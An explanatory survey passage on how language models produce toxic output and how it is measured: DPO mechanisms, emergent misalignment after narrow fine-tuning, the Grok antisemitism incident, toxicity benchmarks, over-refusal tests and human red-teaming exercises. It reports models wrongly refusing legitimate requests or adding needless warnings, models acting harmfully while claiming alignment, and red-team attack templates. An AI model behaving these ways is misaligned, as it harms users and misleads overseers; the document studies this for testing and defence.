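Post-training makes toxic output much rarer, but the ability to produce it largely survives. The early evidence comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, who studied a common form of preference training called direct preference optimization (DPO). The developer supplies an opening with two continuations, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

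−log σ(β log *P* − β log *N*)

*P* is the probability the model now gives the preferred continuation, divided by the probability it gave before training. *N* is the same ratio for the rejected continuation. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The quantity falls when the preferred text becomes more likely relative to the rejected text, which can happen without the model losing the ability to write the rejected text.

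Lee and colleagues found several internal components in a version of GPT-2 that promote toxic words. Some promoted swear words, others insults to a person's intelligence or sexual terms. They then trained the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the toxic components had hardly changed. Many tiny adjustments elsewhere had shifted the model's activity so that it no longer switched them on. When the researchers made just seven of these components ten times easier to activate, the score rose to 0.458, and the model wrote as fluently as before.

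Later work has corrected part of this account. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three newer models with up to eight billion parameters. They took the 256 units most associated with toxicity in each model and set their activity to its level after training. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Roughly half of the units pushed the text away from toxicity and the others pushed towards it, with a net effect of slightly less toxic text. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also describes toxicity as spread across many layers, and reports poor results from trying to erase it with a method similar to one for removing knowledge.

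The correction moves the ability without removing it. Yang and colleagues also cite a finding that removing the right 3% of a model's parameters can undo its safety training, and another that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. If the second finding is right, a reply that begins badly is likely to continue badly.

All of this work used fairly small models whose internals anyone can examine. Commercial developers combine several kinds of post-training and rarely let outsiders examine the resulting models, so the mechanism in the largest chatbots may differ. Jailbreaks still sometimes succeed against these chatbots, which suggests that they also have the ability to produce such output. A low failure rate on polite requests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to hostile ones, and any further training is a reason to test again.

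### The text a model is continuing

A model continues the conversation it is given, including its tone. Mendu and colleagues tested this on six base models with 10,376 openings from web pages. They counted a failure for 76% of the toxic openings and about 10% of the harmless ones. The contrast is real, but the 76% is probably too high. For toxic openings, the grader judged the opening and the continuation together, so it could mark the passage as toxic even if the model had continued it politely. They had also cut each passage at the point where a toxic continuation seemed most likely.

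A prompt can affect toxicity more than the training data does. Gehman and colleagues tested a model that wrote in the style of Wikipedia. Without a prompt, it was clearly less toxic than the others, but when it continued sentences from the wider web, the difference mostly disappeared. Some prompts led every model in the study to write something highly toxic. Some of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others were harmless and ended with an opening quotation mark or partway through a phrase that people often finish with a swear word. Testers should therefore include harmless prompts that leave an obvious place for an insult.

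Post-training weakens this habit of imitation without removing it, and role-play is a deliberate way to bring it back. If a user or deployer tells a chatbot to play a bitter, bigoted old man, the most likely next line is something that man would say. Even a request about style may lead the model to take on a character. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, an experiment posted on a forum, found that released models strongly avoid swearing, but when a prompt pushes them into it, their answers also become worse in other ways. A single informal experiment is weak evidence, but a tester can easily check the idea by asking a model the same questions with and without the character.

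Long conversations can drift towards toxic output for a similar reason. Each reply becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a slightly cruel joke in one turn makes a crueller one more likely in the next. This follows from how language models work, but the experiments with web openings do not measure it because they tested only single continuations. Measuring how quickly a given chatbot drifts requires tests with many turns.

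### Operator instructions: Grok in July 2025

The system prompt contains the deployer's standing instructions to the model. The user normally doesn't see it, and the deployer can change it in minutes without retraining the model.

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which answers people publicly on the social network X. In July 2025 Grok posted a series of antisemitic and violent messages. It praised Adolf Hitler, as JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content* reported, and called itself "MechaHitler". On 8 July xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). xAI apologized and gave a longer explanation that Saturday.

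xAI traced the behaviour to an update on 7 July, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as saying that the update had unexpectedly brought back "a set of deprecated instructions" affecting how Grok interpreted users' posts. These instructions led Grok to copy the tone and context of posts on X even when they were extremist, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X. The company then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

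xAI said that the underlying model was not the cause. The timing supports the company's account of the update, but xAI was explaining a failure of its own product, and the published prompt shows only the new instructions. Nor does a faulty instruction clear the model. An instruction to match the tone of a post can only bring out what the model is able and willing to write, and a model with firmer post-training might have declined to imitate an extremist. Running the same posts through Grok with and without the old instructions would show how much each contributed.

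The case is good evidence that a change outside the model can turn a public chatbot hateful overnight. It also shows the limits of testing a model only once, before release. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by US Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked what tests xAI completes before it deploys an update. It also asked about an update of 14 May 2025, after which Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI had blamed that incident on an "unauthorized modification" and promised more checks. If the instructions caused both problems, a test of the model without them would have missed both, so testers need to test the complete product and retest it whenever its instructions change.

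### Narrow training that spreads

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on examples of a particular task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The answers included encouragement to self-harm, claims that AI should enslave humans and "rampant sexism", according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post by researchers who followed up the work. Experts whom Betley and colleagues surveyed before publication had not expected the effect.

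Other teams have since produced the effect in many ways. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports it with several other datasets, after reinforcement learning (training by reward) and in models that had never had safety training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Swearing seems to be enough as well. In the forum experiment on profanity, a model fine-tuned on about 2,000 answers that gave sound advice in vulgar language changed its behaviour broadly, though the resulting character differed from the one that insecure code produces. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* lists even odder cases, including a report of the effect after training only on aesthetic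 preferences.

Wang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona" feature. It controlled the effect more strongly than any other pattern they identified. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that, in ordinary training text, this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. This suggests that the model learned to represent many characters during pre-training. Sabotaged code is more typical of a malicious character than of a helpful assistant, so training on it moves the model towards the malicious character, who is also rude and sexist.

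Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, support this account with four open models. By strengthening single features, they made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of cases, and they could also reverse the change. Further training on human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas training on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. Training a model to reply as an unpleasant character seems to matter more than training it on what such people write. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* offers a rival explanation, that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart. Researchers have not settled how much each process contributes.

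Emergent misalignment is well established, but its size varies a great deal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven across test questions. A sceptical reader of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* commented that the insecure-code result had been far weaker in open models, with around 5% of answers misaligned. The published rates also cover much more than toxicity, such as polite advice to make a ruinous investment. Nearly all the evidence comes from researchers who set out to cause the effect, and it is unknown how much the effect adds to toxic output in chatbots that people use.

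Anyone who deploys a fine-tuned model should still test it on subjects far from the training task, instead of relying only on its answers about itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad data, such as poor medical advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, but others behaved harmfully while describing themselves as aligned AI systems.

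Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later training on harmless data and other remedies hid the problem from general tests, but it still appeared when prompts resembled the original training material. A tester who knows what a model was fine-tuned on should therefore write some prompts in the same style, even if the model has passed a general test.

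## Testing a model with fixed sets of prompts

The most repeatable way to look for toxic output is to test a model with a fixed list of prompts. A tester chooses the prompts, samples one or more replies to each, grades the replies and reports how many were toxic. Someone else can then run the same list on another model, or on the same model after an update, and compare the results.

Each of these steps affects the result. Some prompt lists contain ordinary sentences, and others contain only requests that a model should refuse. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt politely nine times and rudely the tenth. A tester who samples only one reply will probably miss the failure. The grader, whether a person or a program, makes mistakes. The tester must also decide whether to report the share of replies that are toxic or the larger share of prompts that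 led to at least one toxic reply.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts in 2020, when people used language models mostly to complete text. The prompts are the first halves of web sentences and average about 12 tokens (the units a model reads and writes, usually words or parts of words). The model generated 25 continuations of each prompt, each at most 20 tokens long, so it did little more than finish the sentence. Perspective API then scored each continuation from 0 to 1, an estimate of the probability that the text is toxic. The researchers counted a text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. By that standard, about 22,000 of the prompts were toxic and 77,000 were not.

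At least a third of the non-toxic prompts must be harmless openings of sentences that turned toxic later. Half of the sentences came from the two most toxic bands, so about 50,000 full sentences were toxic, but only 22,000 first halves were. A model that predicts web text well should therefore give some of the non-toxic prompts toxic continuations, which makes them a harder test than a random sample of harmless web sentences would have been.

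Gehman and colleagues reported two numbers for each model, both based on 25 continuations of each prompt. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more. They meant the first to measure how bad the worst output is and the second to measure how often toxic output occurs. But the score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, so a maximum of 0.9 means the text was very likely toxic by the scorer's estimate, not that it was especially vile.

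| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, web style | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

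All five were base models, with no post-training to make them polite. (CTRL is a single model that writes in the style of a chosen source, and the researchers tested two of its styles.) On non-toxic prompts, every toxicity probability was near or above 0.5. GPT-3 did no better than the small version of GPT-2 in the test, although it has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many.

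The set also allowed a comparison of remedies for GPT-2. Blocking every word on a list of slurs and swear words lowered the model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43. Evidently, the model still had many other ways to write text that Perspective API scores as toxic. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered the probability to 0.23.

### One failure in 25 tries

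A toxicity probability of 0.5 can sound as if half of what the model writes is toxic. The rate per continuation may be far lower. If each continuation has the same probability *p* of being toxic, the earlier formula gives the chance of at least one failure in *k* tries as

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

This probability equals 0.5 when *k* is 25 and *p* is 1 − 0.5^(1/25), or about 2.7%. By the same calculation, the five models' results on non-toxic prompts, from 0.44 to 0.60, correspond to rates between 2.3% and 3.6%.

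This calculation assumes that all prompts are equally risky, which they are not. Suppose half of the prompts never lead to a toxic continuation and the other half do so 20% of the time. Nearly all of the risky prompts will produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, so the toxicity probability is again about 0.5, but the average rate is now 10%. If the risky half always led to toxic text, the average would be 50%. A published toxicity probability of 0.5 is therefore compatible with any average rate from 2.7% to 50%. The equal-risk rate of 2.7% is the minimum because, once a prompt is almost certain to produce at least one toxic continuation, any more it produces raise the average without raising the toxicity probability.

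The uncertainty disappears without a prompt, because every passage then starts from the same point. GPT-2's 33% chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 unprompted tries means that 1.6% of its passages were toxic. The 93% chance for the copy trained further on toxic documents corresponds to 10% of passages. The copy's rate is more than six times GPT-2's, but its published figure is only nearly three times as high, because toxicity probabilities close to 1 hide large differences between models.

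The expected maximum also grows with the number of passages generated. For unprompted GPT-2, it was 0.44 over 25 passages and 0.65 over 100. Most of the five models passed 0.9 within 1,000 passages. Both metrics are hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the number of passages.

Even the original paper may compare methods over different numbers of tries. One method for reducing toxicity, PPLM, adjusts GPT-2's internal activity as it writes. It had the lowest toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, at 0.17. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for ordinary GPT-2, so the researchers sampled only ten continuations per prompt. If the 0.17 is for ten tries, it could rise to as much as 0.37 over 25 tries. Further training on non-toxic documents, which had a probability of 0.23 over 25 tries, might then be the better method.

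Reporting the worst of many tries is still useful, because when a popular service receives the same question thousands of times, somebody will get the worst reply. The average rate is the relevant number for one person asking once. A tester who has sampled 25 replies can easily publish both.

### Longer prompts and more languages

RealToxicityPrompts is entirely in English. Other researchers had translated it, but a translation can make an insult milder or miss what counts as offensive in another culture. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) instead uses text in 17 languages, found by searching more than 100 million web documents. It has 25,000 prompts per language, again split equally among four bands of toxicity. Each prompt is half a document rather than half a sentence and averages about 400 tokens, so the model has much more text to imitate.

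Toxic text was hard to find in some languages because the makers of one large web collection had already removed pages containing blocklisted words. In nine languages, including Czech, Dutch and Arabic, fewer than one in 10,000 documents sampled from the collection were toxic. Jain and colleagues made up the shortfall with about 70,000 machine-translated prompts, roughly a sixth of the total.

The researchers tested 62 models on a smaller set of 5,000 prompts per language. Each model wrote ten completions of up to 512 tokens for each prompt. Because the same group tested all the models with prompts from the same collection and scored them in the same way, the results also provide an independent comparison across developers. The main result is average toxicity, the mean Perspective score over all completions. Two chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 had the lowest averages, at 0.078 and 0.088,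 followed by a chat version of Qwen at 0.091. Base models had the highest, including two from the Pythia family at about 0.33. Post-training generally made models less toxic, and the choice of preference-training method made no significant difference.

An average toxicity of 0.078 could come from a few completions with high scores or many with low ones, so it does not mean that 7.8% of completions were toxic. The choice of metric can also reverse the ranking of two models. In languages with plentiful training text, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had a higher average toxicity than the open model BLOOMZ-7B1 (0.197 against 0.182). But it produced at least one toxic completion for 26% of prompts, compared with 34% for BLOOMZ-7B1. GPT-3.5-Turbo's toxic completions may have been concentrated on fewer prompts, or it may have written more text that scored just below the cut-off for toxicity.

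Length also complicates the comparison, because a shorter completion has less room for toxic text. GPT-3.5-Turbo's completions averaged 524 characters, while those of the smallest BLOOMZ model averaged 96. Jain and colleagues suspect that this small model scored well partly because its completions were short and poor.

Jain and colleagues found that three multilingual model families were least toxic in Russian and Dutch and highly toxic in Hindi and Czech. They conclude that toxicity falls as the amount of text available in a language rises, and suggest that models get too little safety training in languages such as Hindi. The trend is modest. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average toxicity rose from 0.197 in the languages with the most text to 0.216 in those with the least, and BLOOMZ-7B1 was least toxic in the middle group. Perspective API may also give similar text higher toxicity scores in some languages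 than in others, which would distort the comparison. The study is good evidence that testing only in English is not enough, but weaker evidence about which languages are worst.

Jain and colleagues also examined whether toxicity varies with model size. Among the Pythia models, which share the same training data and differ mainly in their number of parameters, toxicity rose with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off. Across base models from different families, size and toxicity were almost unrelated. A larger model may be better at imitating the rare toxic parts of its training data, but differences in the data and training affect toxicity more.

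### Newer open models

In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) tested seven open models with prompts from DecodingTrust, a collection with one set of toxic prompts and one of non-toxic prompts. For two of the models, they tested both the base version and the version the developer had trained to follow instructions. The table shows what they call toxicity probability.

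| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 4.7% | 79.3% |

Instruction training reduced the figure for Llama about eightfold on non-toxic prompts, but only by about a third on toxic ones. The trained models had mostly stopped introducing toxicity, but they still often continued it when the prompt was toxic. A test with only non-toxic prompts would have made the training look far more effective than a test with only toxic ones.

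These percentages are not comparable with the 2020 figures, even though the metric has the same name. Zhang and colleagues describe toxicity probability as the average score over many outputs, and expected maximum toxicity as the highest score a model could reach. Their results don't fit those descriptions, because base Mistral has a probability of 99.5% on toxic prompts but a maximum of 0.86, and an average can't exceed a maximum. The percentages are more likely to be shares of prompts or outputs that passed a cut-off. The difference between base and trained models is large enough to be meaningful despite the unclear definitions, but the percentages can't reliably be converted into rates per reply.

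When failures are rare, the main difficulty is sampling enough replies per prompt. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) studied which words in a prompt lead a model to write toxic text. They sampled replies from Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller OLMo-2 1B, replaced part of the prompt with underscores, and sampled again. Ten replies per prompt were enough for political slant or sentiment, but they used 100 for toxicity. If 3% of replies to a prompt are toxic, a sample of ten will contain no toxic replies about 74% of the time, while a sample of 100 will contain none about 5% of the time.

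Hiding a single word was usually enough to bring the share of toxic replies below the researchers' threshold, and most prompts had four or five different words or phrases that worked. This is an easy way to find out which words trigger toxic replies, but some of them may have seemed important only by chance. If the true rate is 3%, about one in five batches of 100 replies will contain at most one toxic reply, even if nobody changes the prompt. Testers should therefore sample again before concluding that a word matters.

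### OpenAI's challenging prompts

Developers usually test whether a chatbot's reply breaks the rules they set for it, which is different from measuring how toxic it sounds. Jain and colleagues compared Perspective API with Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, and concluded that toxicity and unsafety are related but distinct. Calmly worded instructions for a burglary would break the rules even though a toxicity test would not flag them.

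OpenAI used to report a set of Standard evaluations for disallowed content. Its newer models passed nearly all of them, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the set had become "relatively saturated". A saturated test can't distinguish between good models. If one model fails two prompts in 1,000 and another fails one, the difference could easily be chance. OpenAI therefore introduced the Challenging Prompts, taken from real conversations in which its existing models had not given ideal replies.

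The score is the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI tests the model without the product's filters. For the models in ChatGPT, it uses the lowest reasoning setting, at which the model thinks least before it replies, because most people use ChatGPT that way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, has scores for six models or versions. The table gives the share of replies that broke the rules.

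| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Disallowed sexual content | 11.2% | 16.4% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.8% | 17.1% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 7.8% | 3.4% |
| Gore | 18.8% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 23.5% | 13.5% |

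The failure rate for disallowed sexual content fell from 16.4% to 1.1% with one update to GPT-5.5 Instant, then rose to 8.6% in GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress is evidently not steady, and a result for one version may be out of date a month later. OpenAI considers Sol comparable to the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant in every category except gore and disallowed sexual content. OpenAI applies an additional safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic text from reaching users, so the product's failure rate should be lower than the model's 8.6%.

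The increase in hate failures from 0% to 3.5% probably means little. The six hate scores exactly match what models would get if they failed none, one or two of 57 conversations. A larger set could produce the same scores, but OpenAI's extremism scores also fit a small set, of 53. With 57 conversations, a model that truly failed 5% of the time would still get a perfect score about once in 20 runs. A perfect score therefore suggests that failures are uncommon on such prompts, and readers can ignore differences of a point or two unless the developer gives a margin of error.

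Choosing conversations because a model failed them also distorts the results. Suppose a model fails a certain conversation three times in ten, and one of those failures puts the conversation in the test set. If the developer runs the same model again, it will probably pass, although it hasn't improved. A new model also has an advantage over older ones, because the test consists of conversations the older models failed. OpenAI reduces the problem by rerunning older models on the current test, but this can't remove it entirely, because the test is still made up of those models' weak points.

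Prompts chosen because older models fail on them can greatly exaggerate a newer model's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a fixed set of attacks that other models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it therefore expects those earlier models to score low. On attacks involving moderate violence, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to give unsafe help 21.6% of the time, and Astra refused 94.7% of the time. Some of this improvement is probably real, because half of the attacks came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, but the gap between the two scores is a poor estimate of how much Astra improved.

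On the Challenging Prompts, Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well as their predecessors. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the card, describes gore as the only category that is not yet saturated and suggests that much of the remaining gore is harmless. If so, the Challenging Prompts are becoming saturated, like the Standard test they replaced. OpenAI was still using them in October 2026 to test GPT-6.1 Terra, according to its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

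None of these percentages measures how often a model produces such output in ordinary use. In July, OpenAI predicted that about 0.07% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in everyday traffic would contain disallowed sexual content. The August version failed on 8.6% of the Challenging Prompts, a rate more than 100 times as high.

### Voice models

Voice models need separate tests because people speak to a voice assistant differently from how they type. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes two sets of prompts for a pair of voice models released in July 2026. The first set contains recordings, shared with users' consent, of conversations that the previous voice models had handled badly. OpenAI made the second set by generating text from its own safety rules to cover difficult or rare cases, then converting it into speech.

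| Category and source of prompts | Previous voice model | GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, real recordings | 4% | 3% |
| Sexual content, generated prompts | 24% | 3% |
| Hate, generated prompts | 13% | 0% |
| Gore, generated prompts | 39% | 3% |

The smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini, showed the same pattern for sexual content. Its failure rate fell from 15% to 5% on generated prompts but rose from 3% to 5% on real recordings, an increase that OpenAI calls statistically insignificant. The new models therefore avoid sexual content far better than the old ones on generated prompts, but only about as well on real recordings.

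OpenAI explains that generated prompts present clear, deliberate risks, while real users are often ambiguous, talk for longer and keep pushing. Failures on the real recordings can also be subtler and less severe. Another possible explanation is that text generated from the rules resembles the examples a developer trains its models on, which would make the generated test easier for newly trained models. Either way, the results on real recordings are a better guide to how the models will handle difficult users. The generated set is still useful for testing hate and gore, because the set of real recordings has no category for either.

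### Counting refusals of legitimate requests

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on nearly every test described so far. Perspective API would give "I can't help with that" a low toxicity score, and the reply breaks no rule against hateful or sexual content. A low failure rate is good only if the model also answers legitimate requests, so testers need a second set of prompts to check that it does.

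The useful prompts for the second list resemble bad requests, since hardly any model refuses an obviously harmless one. They might include a question about the history of a slur, a love scene between adults or a request to translate a racist pamphlet for a museum. The tester reports the share that the model refuses. Dai and colleagues made this kind of measurement with neutral encyclopedia text.

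OpenAI plots how often each model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. GPT-6 Astra did better than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models on both measures, and was less likely to add unnecessary or judgmental warnings. Improvement on both is stronger evidence of progress than a lower failure rate alone, because a model can't achieve it just by refusing more. OpenAI cautions that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores against jailbreaks may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well.

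The card's biology tests show the trade-off. On requests for severely dangerous information, GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe replies 5.7% of the time and Astra 0.2%. Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless biology questions and Astra 2.2%. SecureBio, an outside tester, used its own questions on a version with safeguards switched on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol, but wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%.

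A developer might accept that trade-off when the danger is a biological weapon, but it is harder to justify for rude or erotic text. Suppose that one request in 1,000 seeks hateful text and the other 999 are legitimate. If wrongful refusals rise from 1% to 2%, the model turns away about ten more people per 1,000 requests to stop at most one bad reply. The actual number would be smaller, because the prompts in an over-refusal test are harder than ordinary requests. But legitimate requests are so much more common than bad ones that even a small rise in wrongful refusals affects many people.

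### Why scores from different cards do not compare

In August 2026, OpenAI's text model GPT-5.6 Sol failed 8.6% of the Challenging Prompts for sexual content, while its voice model GPT-Live-1 had failed 3% of the real recordings a month earlier. These rates do not show which model is safer, because each test consists of conversations that a different set of older models had handled badly, and it is not known which test is harder.

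The same problem affects successive cards for the same product. OpenAI warns readers against comparing scores with those in earlier cards, because its rules, graders and data change. In the GPT-5.6 card, it merged its overlapping hate and harassment categories and renamed the violence category "gore" without changing the test. Suppose a model failed 1% of the old hate prompts and 5% of the old harassment prompts. With equal numbers of each, the failure rate for the merged category would be 3%, and a reader who compared it with the old hate score would think the model now failed three times as often. The commentary *GPT-5.6 The System Card* criticizes such changes for making many of the measurements incompatible with past cards.

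By the time of the Astra card, the metric had also changed to cover a model's actions, such as those it takes through connected software, in addition to the text of its reply. The same model name can also refer to different versions, because OpenAI updates models after release and tests the latest versions. In the table above, the three columns for GPT-5.5 Instant differ by up to 15 percentage points on disallowed sexual content.

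Companies differ in how they test their models as well as in their rules, which further complicates comparisons between them. Each developer may build its difficult prompts from its own models' failures, which makes the test especially hard for those models. Some developers may test the model alone, and others may test it with its filters.

The safest comparison is between models in the same table, where one tester has used the same prompts, settings and grader for all of them. To compare models from two companies, someone has to run both on one set of prompts, as Jain and colleagues did. Testers should also run an over-refusal test on each model and state how many replies they sampled per prompt. Keeping some prompts private helps, because developers can train on any published list, and a model may then do well on that list without doing better elsewhere.

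## Red-teaming with people

Unlike a fixed prompt, a person can adapt to the model's replies. After a refusal, they can rephrase the request, build up to it over ten turns or try an idea that nobody planned in advance. People therefore find failures that fixed prompts don't reveal, but what they find depends on who they are, what the organisers tell them and how long they keep trying.

### Setting up an exercise

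Organisers first decide whom to recruit. Invited experts can explore a risk in depth, but whoever picks them may overlook whole areas of expertise. Crowds are more varied but usually have little time. In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that crowds kept to failures that were quick to produce, so harder ones might go untested. They suggest combining experts with a crowd and involving people from the groups that bad output is most likely to hurt.

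Testers' instructions can be as loose as a request to make the model misbehave. *STAR* (2024) describes a more directed approach, in which a program wrote each tester's instructions from up to five randomly chosen elements. When testers had to break a rule about hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. This sends testers towards groups they might not have thought of. Using these instructions, 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations with a company's model in January 2024.

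The organisers also choose which version of the system to test. Experts sometimes test a model without its usual safeguards. The model alone and the finished product can fail at different rates, so the organisers should record the exact model, system prompt and filters.

The time spent on red-teaming varies widely. Crowd testers in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. A short session will miss failures that need a long conversation. The testers in *STAR* chose when to stop, and their conversations averaged about 16 turns.

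Testers should save every conversation, including failed attempts, because they need the total to calculate a success rate. They should also note their goal and the kind of user they were imitating. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets and found that the interviewees often overlooked the context of a conversation and the particular user. Without those details, someone reading the record can't tell whether a crude joke was told to an adult or a child.

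Someone other than the tester should review each claimed success, since testers have a reason to overrate their own work. In *STAR*, the testers gave a first judgement, and other people then graded the conversation. When an attack targeted a particular group, the graders belonged to that group. The project also had arbitrators.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, set the pattern for many later exercises. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States attacked Anthropic's models 38,961 times. An earlier public dataset of such attacks had about 5,000 conversations. Crowdworker pay alone came to at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack.

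Workers had instructions to "make the AI behave badly" and a short list of possible topics. Before each attack, the worker wrote a brief description of the plan. At every turn the model offered two replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one. In a four-turn conversation, the worker saw eight replies, any of which could be a failure by the model. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

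Ganguli and colleagues compared four kinds of model, each with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

- The plain model was a base model that had seen one example conversation, to make it act as an assistant.
- The prompted model had seen 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies each time and offered the two that a separate scoring model judged least harmful.
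- The reinforcement-learning model had learned to write replies that the scoring model rated highly.

The interface assigned workers to models at random and did not reveal which model they were attacking. This makes the comparison between models much fairer than if each had faced a different team.

Workers rated about 35% of attacks as successful. That figure is weighted towards the largest prompted model, which received nearly half of the attacks. Anthropic was using that model to collect training data for the scoring model.

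The rejection sampling model was the hardest to attack, although Ganguli and colleagues thought this might be because it often gave evasive answers. The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one. This surprised them, since the same 14 examples had reduced toxicity in their earlier tests with fixed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They suggest that those prompts are less adversarial than a person in conversation.

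The effect of size is less clear. By the workers' ratings, larger models were neither easier nor harder to attack. Ganguli and colleagues also used the scoring model to grade the worst reply in each conversation, and by that measure larger reinforcement-learning models were harder to attack. But those models had been trained to get high scores from the same scoring model, so some of the improvement was to be expected, and the workers' ratings don't independently confirm that size made them safer.

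About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, and some were much better at it than others. A few workers saved effort with a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group, then changed the letter and the group. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, so repeating an easy attack paid better than inventing a new one. Adjusting for differences in workers' skill did not change the main results, but the collection still reflects the ideas of a small number of people.

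To check the ratings, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations, half with the largest prompted model and half with the largest reinforcement-learning model. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.32 for the five-point ratings of the attacker and reviewers together. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker, so people still often disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

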